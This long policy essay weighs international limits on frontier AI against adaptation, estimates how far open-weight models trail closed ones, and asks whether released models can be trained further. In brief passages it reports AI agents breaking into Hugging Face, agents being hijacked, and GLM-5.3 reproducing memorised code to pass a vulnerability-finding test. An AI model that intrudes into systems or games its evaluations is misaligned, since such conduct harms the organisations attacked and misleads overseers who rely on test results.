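If the United States and China act too late to keep a dangerous model private, people everywhere will have to live with it. Some researchers think governments should plan for that and focus on defences that work no matter who has the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build them. They want adaptation to complement such controls, whereas a thorough sceptic of limits would replace the controls with adaptation.

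The sceptic's case combines three claims: others will soon exceed any limit on the frontier, one more open release adds little to the danger, and open models help defenders, researchers and smaller states. Most people who defend one of these claims do not reject all international limits.

### Why a limit would erode

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why limits become harder to enforce over time. The best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A government can track the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from having a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a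 world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

MIRI's proposed training limits would face the same problem. The 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, against an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5's training run. At the threefold yearly improvement in methods that the drafters cite, a year's work on those chips would be enough to train a GPT-5 equivalent after

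ln(6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 5 × 10²³) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.4 years.

This figure is rough, and MIRI's proposed ban on research would lengthen the wait. If the ban slowed progress in methods to a factor of 1.5 a year, the wait would be about twelve years.

Toner says her argument doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier, and she thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But a long freeze turns the frontier into a fixed level of capability. If the two governments stop progress at a capability score of 100, they have to keep everyone from reaching 101, even as better methods make 101 easier to reach. Her argument therefore counts against a freeze meant to last decades, but much less against one meant to last two or three years.

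The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. Since publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, they doubt that nonproliferation can gain more time than that. To gain more, a government would have to restrict open weights, require licences for releases and perhaps control the movement of researchers. They fear these powers would grow with each new technology.

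The lead of a few months that Kapoor and Narayanan cite reflects competition without any agreement to stop. Chinese developers catch up by training better models, which they would have to stop doing under an agreement that Beijing enforced. Frontier training also depends on a limited supply of advanced chips, though running a finished model takes far fewer. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive against a limit that only American companies obey, but to extend it to a joint limit, they would need to show that one of the governments would cheat or that smaller projects could evade inspectors.

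### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Defenders of open release often ask how much a new model adds to the danger that already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the international review cited above, defines marginal risk as the added risk of an open release compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If R(A) is the total risk when people have the set of tools A, the marginal risk of releasing model m is

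R(A with m) − R(A).

A new open-weight release can add close to nothing to what the public already has, even if the model is very capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The open models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were already public and did about as well, so someone looking for this kind of help gained little from gpt-oss. But the public already had a lot of this help, since the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

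Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the public models of today create a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and governments permit any release that raises the current figure by no more than a tenth. If every leading release uses the whole allowance, the annual risk after n releases is 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ per cent. These numbers are invented:

| Release | Annual risk afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
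|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.11% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 12th | 0.31% | 0.03 points | 0.21 points |
| 24th | 0.98% | 0.09 points | 0.88 points |

The total risk rises almost tenfold over 24 releases, although no single release adds as much as a tenth of a percentage point. At one leading release every two months, this would take four years. The increase goes unnoticed because each released model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. The 2025 report compares this to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. A fixed ceiling of 0.5 per cent on total risk would have stopped the series at the seventeenth release, but nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to enforce that ceiling.

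Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to keep the useful part of the idea in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models. They would test a release most heavily if it exceeds the best closed models and lightly if it falls well below them. On its own, this rule would have the same weakness as my invented one. When the closed frontier moves, a model well below it may still be stronger than anything the public has. They also propose red lines for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, which don't move with the frontier, and ask developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress calls for a stricter threshold.

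An international agreement also changes the comparison, because it could hold back several equivalent models at once, even if each would add no risk once the others were released. Marginal risk is therefore a good reason not to restrict models at or below the capability floor, but it is a weak argument for letting everyone raise that floor by releasing more capable ones.

Better defences can offset the accumulation. If defenders remove a share d of the remaining risk between one release and the next, the risk in the example stays level when

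1.1 × (1 − d) = 1,

or when d is about 9 per cent. If they manage only 5 per cent each time, the annual risk after 24 releases is about 0.29 per cent, much better than 0.98 but still almost three times the starting figure. Whether adaptation works thus depends on how fast defences improve compared with the models.

### What open models give to defenders and smaller states

Some advocates of open release think it strengthens those defences. In the July 2026 industry letter on Microsoft's website, 235 companies (by Simon Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development*) argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. Nvidia then founded an alliance that describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

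An incident that same month gives the argument some support. Agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and when its staff asked frontier models for help analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* recounts. This is one case, and closed developers could reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, though a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

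Relying on open models can also create security weaknesses. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness doesn't come from openness itself.

Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models reason internally requires the weights, which a closed service doesn't provide. With the weights, outside auditors can check a developer's claims, and communities that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their own language or run it without a reliable internet connection. A country with the weights also depends less on a foreign company's decisions.

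A freeze would preserve most of these benefits, since everyone could keep the models already released. But it would stop developers who are behind from catching up. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports this concern from several critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer of open-source AI backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects that a slowdown arranged privately among companies would lock in the leaders' advantage.

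These objections are serious, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that limits cannot hold. Bellamy's complaint assumes that a freeze would work well enough to keep his institute six months behind. If open developers would soon overtake the limit anyway, the leaders' advantage wouldn't last. A government could partly answer him by letting weaker developers train up to the frozen frontier, though this would raise the capability floor.

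Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also has a commercial reason to favour open models. He has said that "free AI should be great for chips", and he thinks a world that relied on one model would be much more vulnerable, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*. By December he was more guarded. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, his prepared remarks for a meeting with US lawmakers, he supported access to both open and closed models "with rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". He didn't say who should do the evaluating or whether a bad result should block a release.

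The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the suitable range of capability is narrow, because a model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish. The schedule would commit the United States to raising the floor at regular intervals, and its negotiators would have to suspend the schedule if they wanted a rollback.

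Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, comes closer to rejecting formal rules altogether. He said a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after completing its own process, NDTV Profit reported in August. A detailed list of forbidden techniques might well become outdated that quickly, but a duty to report large chip clusters, or to test a model before publishing it, should last considerably longer.

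### The lag as time to adapt

Toner's alternative to lasting nonproliferation starts with what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, even if nobody can stop the capability from spreading.

For a particular threat, let L be the lag, F the warning time before a frontier model first has the capability, and D the time needed to put a defence in place. The defence is ready when

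D ≤ F + L.

A software company may be able to fix a known flaw within weeks, but replacing the old computer systems in a country's hospitals takes years. If open-weight models match a dangerous capability six months after it first appears, and the defence takes two years, forecasters have to predict the threat eighteen months before any model poses it.

Governments can shorten D by starting early. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, suggests helping operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, and building the best available models into defensive software. She also mentions defenses against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress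 stopped.

Better tests and forecasts lengthen F. Delaying open releases lengthens L, and Toner supports such delays as long as nobody mistakes them for permanent control. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI used a similar delay with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to prepare that they would not have had with an immediate release.

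Here, restricting releases complements adaptation more than it competes with it. A freeze could also help, because as long as models improve, defenders face new threats before they have finished dealing with the old ones. If progress stopped at 100, open models might still catch up, but new threats would appear much more slowly, and defenders would have a better chance of getting slow defences in place.

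### Whether defence can keep up

Extra time won't help if attacking still takes fewer resources than defending. An attacker may need to succeed only once, against the least protected target, while defenders have to protect everyone. The usual example is biology, where Amodei worries about a virus that takes years to defend against. MIRI's plan, which leaves existing models in use, has to halt development before any model makes such an attack easy.

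Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of security work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers brought down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. The precedent is encouraging for large software companies, which can pay people to find and fix flaws, but less so for small hospitals that install updates late.

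Kapoor and Narayanan argue that information is only one obstacle to making biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. In OpenAI's results, open models already came close to expert scores on questions about practical know-how in 2025, which weakens that obstacle somewhat, but answering questions is still much easier than doing the laboratory work. Materials and equipment look like the stronger obstacles, which makes screening DNA orders one of the more promising defences. But screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, including those abroad, so it too requires international cooperation.

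Defenders may also have the advantage of better models. Toner thinks that in some cases a newer frontier model could protect against attacks planned with an older open one. This advantage shrinks as the lag between open and frontier models does, and someone still has to install the defenses the better model designs. She also considers whether a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case the buffer for those models would be close to zero.

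Adaptation needs capable governments, just as a treaty does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at passing laws, funding local defences and coordinating many agencies, all of which adaptation requires. They argue that better policymaking is hard to achieve but worth the effort, because societies will need it for later technologies too. Even partial adaptation helps. If half the country's hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer, whereas a training limit that leaves out one major power may achieve very little. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and warn that its failure will do more damage in a society that has neglected its defences.

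Adaptation offers little to people whose main fear is losing control of superintelligent AI. Toner says she is less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than humans, because nobody has experience with such a problem. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

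## How far open models trail, and what a limit can still hold back

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. It affects how long defenders have to prepare and how much capability a rollback could still remove. Recent estimates range from about two to eight months. They differ mostly because researchers tested different things and used different definitions of a match.

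### When the lag was a year

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. Its best-known example was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out. Ranges such as 6 to 18 months, still cited in discussions of AI limits, come from that work. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Llama 3.1-405B also took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

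Meta took sixteen months to match GPT-4 with Llama 3.1-405B, but the model was still roughly level with the best in the world because the frontier had hardly moved in that time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in mid-2024, was only about four points above GPT-4. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B as on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

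Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen much faster since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That month, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A two-point difference amounted to more than seven months of progress at the pace of 2023 and early 2024, but amounts to less than two months at the present pace. A shorter lag in months therefore doesn't prove that open developers have closed the gap in capability.

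### What the current estimates measure

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models released since January 2023. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how long after the first closed model the first open model got there. Open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open model counted as matching a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored a point lower.

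Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

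Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. Kimi K2.6 also beats GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, so measuring the lag from the closed model it most recently overtook gives a larger number. The gap in points also depends on the date. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

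Hacking is the dangerous skill that researchers have measured best. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and estimated that they trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes results from 70 short tasks, suited to anyone from a technically minded beginner to an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.

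The other results come from simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack alone. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking appears to have narrowed.

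The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), gave a less favorable estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting it about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks from five domains. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 had general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

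At the other extreme, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. It compared each open model that beat all earlier open models with the first closed model to score at least as high. The lag between the two peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026.

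The different tests disagree even about the same files:

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| US government general tests | 8 months | 6 months |
| US government hacking tests | no estimate | 4 months |
| UK short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK simulated network attack | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

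A negotiator could truthfully cite a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to play down open models, or two months to play them up.

The most recent estimate, again for hacking, comes from an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. On an index built from cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. According to an August 2025 entry in the same list, models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. A person without access to a server therefore waits only some months longer than the other estimates suggest.

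Some analysts think the lag is shrinking steadily. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each era. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

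If that continued, the next era's first model would have an open equal within about three months. But three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends a lot on the choice of starting model and also on the benchmark. On WeirdML, no open model had matched o1-preview's generation after 11 months, including the R1 update that Cloutier and colleagues count as having caught up. They also describe a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. This cycle is more convincing than the halving, and it implies that the lag can lengthen again whenever someone finds another such method.

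### Why private tests show a wider gap

Developers can train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark until its score rises, and sometimes the benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data by accident. Developers can't prepare so directly for a private benchmark, whose questions the testers keep secret. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models with similar public scores. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because open models' developers optimise harder for public benchmarks, and lists this as a reason its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

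Open developers have good reason to do so, because a company that gives its model away depends on published scores to attract attention, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can also learn from millions of paying users what their models do badly. The testing may also account for part of the difference. Testers often run an open model on another company's servers to keep private questions from reaching the developer, and a poorly configured server can lower the model's score.

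Familiarity with the code used in a test can inflate a model's result. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reproduced parts of the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing the altered program with a remembered original is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory doesn't by itself explain the gap between open and closed models.

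Tests that few developers would think to train for also show longer lags. Open models trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's benchmark of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The benchmark uses only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, so I wouldn't rely on it alone, but WeirdML also shows a longer lag.

The wider gap is probably more accurate for work that no benchmark covers. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. This is mildly good news for someone planning a rollback, because removing the best closed models would take away more practical ability than an 8-point gap suggests. The measured gap could also be too large. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and a determined attacker would.

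All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Assuming that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, they count 114 days until the public release of Fable 5. Inspectors inside the companies would find models several months ahead of the best ones in the public rankings.

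### What distillation contributes

Distillation is one likely reason for the short lag. A developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model in January 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on R1's outputs and published the result. A developer that distils still needs a good base model, but it avoids much of the work of producing examples and discovering which kinds of reasoning succeed.

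Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation, because developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and benefit from general improvements in training methods. Just knowing that a capability is possible can save a follower months on approaches that fail.

The mix matters for a limit because these sources would stop helping at different times. If the leading companies stopped training but kept selling access to their best models, everyone else could keep distilling from those models until doing so gave them little further help. Better training methods might still let them overtake the leaders. If the companies also withdrew their best models, as a rollback would require, distillation from those models would end immediately, except from outputs that others had already saved.

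### A simple model of the floor

Let F(t) be the frontier's score at time t and L the lag. If open models follow the frontier at a constant distance in time, the floor is

O(t) = F(t − L).

If the frontier also rises by a steady r points a year, the gap between the two is

F(t) − O(t) = rL.

At the recent rate of close to 15 points a year, a four-month lag would produce a gap of 5 points and a six-month lag a gap of 7.5. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points, which fits the stricter six-month estimate better, so I use six months below.

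If governments cap the leading companies at today's frontier, F(0), but don't restrict open developers, the floor reaches the cap when t = L, after about six months. The leaders' advantage shrinks over those months, and then anyone can download models as capable as theirs. If the agreement also stops open developers on the same day, the floor stays about 7.5 points below the cap, as long as nobody improves the released models.

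After the floor reaches the cap, everything depends on whether the followers can continue without anyone to follow. Let s be the share of their usual speed that they could keep up alone. The time until an open model exceeds the cap by x points is

L + x ÷ (sr).

For a model 5 points above the cap, this gives ten months if open developers are fully independent (s = 1) and 22 months if they can work at only a quarter of their usual speed. If they can only imitate, they never reach that level. Open developers' dependence on the leaders therefore protects the cap, but it does little to preserve the leaders' advantage below it, because open developers can still copy existing models.

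Negotiations raise the floor in the same way. Starting from the scores of April 2026, with Kimi K2.6 as the floor and GPT-5.5 Pro as the frontier, the model gives:

| Length of talks | Rise in the floor | Floor at signing | Frontier at signing | Floor compared with the frontier when talks began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 152 | 159 | 8 points below |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 159 | 167 | about level |
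| 12 months | 15 | 167 | 174 | 7 points above |
| 24 months | 30 | 182 | 189 | 22 points above |

Over two years of talks, the floor would rise by somewhat more than the 24 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4. Rolling capability back to 155 was feasible in April 2026 but would have become impossible in less than three months. After six months, models as capable as the best ones on the first day of talks would be free to download.

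Longer talks don't reduce the number of points a rollback could remove, which is always rL. An agreement signed after two years could still lower the frontier by 7 or 8 points, but the frontier would by then be at 189, so it would fall only to 182. If the parties want to keep a particular level of capability out of circulation, the length of the talks matters much more than the exact lag. A two-month error in L moves the floor by 2.5 points, whereas an extra year of talks moves it by 15.

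### What would break the model

The floor rises unevenly. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2.6 sixteen months later, the best open score rose by 18 points, or 14 a year, which fits the model well. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had already reached 145.8 in July 2025, and over the next nine months the best open score rose at only about 8 points a year. Counting instead from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released eleven days after Qwen3-235B and scores 141, makes the rise look twice as fast. A six-month negotiation could coincide with a period of little change or with two large releases.

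The frontier's pace could also change. If the frontier rose by 30 points a year, negotiators would lose as much in 12 months of talks as they do in 24 months in the table. Each skill also has its own floor, so they would need a separate L and r for each skill that worried them.

The model also assumes that whoever catches up will publish their weights. Meta used to release the weights of its best models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a service. Muse Spark scores 155, more than three points above Kimi K2.6, and closed models had first passed 155 only two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the floor would have jumped and the lag would have been about two months. Alibaba also kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed. The lag therefore depends partly on which weights companies choose to publish, and a government could influence that choice without slowing anyone's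 research.

The most doubtful assumption is that followers would keep following at the same distance if the leaders stopped advancing. Every estimate of L comes from a period when the frontier kept rising and open developers could study each new closed model. Nobody has observed a frozen frontier. I expect the prediction to hold fairly well up to the cap, because followers would be reproducing capabilities that already exist, and to become unreliable above it.

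### A test with Claude Mythos Preview

The model can be checked against a capability with a clear date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up over earlier frontier models, with a marked improvement in multi-step attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that it could turn software flaws into complete, working attacks. Given AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

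That is a demanding test, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in capability. AISI warned in July that the recent narrowing of the gap did not show whether open models would repeat that jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It published the weights after a two-week delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so they arrived a little under five months after Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview had scored 83 per cent, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model.

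I give that match little weight. Z.ai ran the test itself, and although GLM-5.3 also beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, it trailed both on a harder benchmark, ExploitBench (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CyberGym has probably become too easy to separate the strongest models. Epoch AI made a similar point about the older benchmarks that people first used to judge Mythos Preview.

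ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, provides better evidence. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran both models itself, and that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7 per cent). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. Anthropic has a reason to stress how capable open models are, because it has argued for testing them before release, but it also has a commercial reason not to concede that a free model equals its own.

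Evidence from outside the benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker across a broader range of hacking skills. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, though that was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Counting back Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months from its release puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. So an open model matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits near the early end of the predicted period, but there is no good evidence that one had matched it at hacking in general by the end of October.

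GLM-5.3 doesn't settle how far open developers would get if every leading company stopped. Z.ai probably had little chance to distil from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave only selected partners access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. That suggests a follower can reproduce a major advance without direct access to the original model. But Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, which AISI also considered a large jump in hacking ability, to paying developers from late April, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

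## Whether released models keep getting more capable

If an agreement stopped every developer on the same day, nobody would publish a better model, but people could still get more out of the models already released. They could train the weights further, connect a model to better tools, or use more computation for each answer. A cap on training computation would limit only the further training, and it would become less effective if researchers found ways to achieve more with a small training run.

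### What further training added to gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety work, in which it measured the effect of further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Most attackers would probably achieve less than the researchers did, because the researchers used OpenAI's own best reinforcement-learning methods.

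For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and on searching the web. For hacking, they used 264 practice puzzles that involve finding a hidden string of text, for example by breaking into a program. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't train the other open models further, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss.

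In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from web access and from the model no longer refusing questions, so the training seems to have added little new knowledge of biology.

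The gain in hacking was smaller still. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. gpt-oss failed mostly for reasons not specific to hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general tasks that need these skills, which probably explains why more hacking practice helped so little.

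On this evidence, further training alone would barely raise the floor. But the evidence is a single study by a company that wanted to publish the model, and the researchers admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. A stronger model might also gain more from the same training, and gpt-oss scores 11 points below Kimi K2.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### When further training helps most

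Further training can add much more if the original developer didn't use the best method. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better on science and maths problems than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new kind of training rather than a large increase in training compute. A few months later, DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1 in a similar way. Once the method was public, anyone who held the weights of an older open model could try it. If an agreement had banned new models in mid-2024 but allowed research and further training, the capability floor might still have risen sharply within a year.

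A newer and much broader study suggests that such jumps are limited to certain skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected benchmark scores for about 7,000 models, nearly all of them further-trained versions of open models. For each amount of compute used to train the original model, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of versions exceed. They then checked whether later models exceeded the limits estimated from earlier ones.

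On the four of six benchmarks that test knowledge and general reasoning, later models exceeded the old ceiling about as rarely as the researchers expected, but the ceiling kept rising in maths. The original models, before any further training, were already close to the ceiling on knowledge tests but far below it in maths and in following instructions. Further training therefore seems to improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge, which fits OpenAI's results in biology.

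The later groups in this study include newly trained models as well as new versions of old ones, so the rise in maths may overstate how much people could have improved an old model. The stable ceilings are better evidence, because if new models with the same training compute did no better, further training of the old ones probably wouldn't have helped much either. However, the main comparison ends in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1, so it mostly predates the spread of reasoning training among open developers.

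### What fits under a limit of 10²³ FLOP

By the calculation of Scher and colleagues, the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days at half their maximum speed. A run at the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, would therefore take 73 days. The published estimates of what developers have spent on reasoning training show how much this would allow:

| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Multiple of the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
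|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ | under 0.001 | under 2 hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | 1 | 73 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | about 6 × 10²³ | 6 | 14 months |

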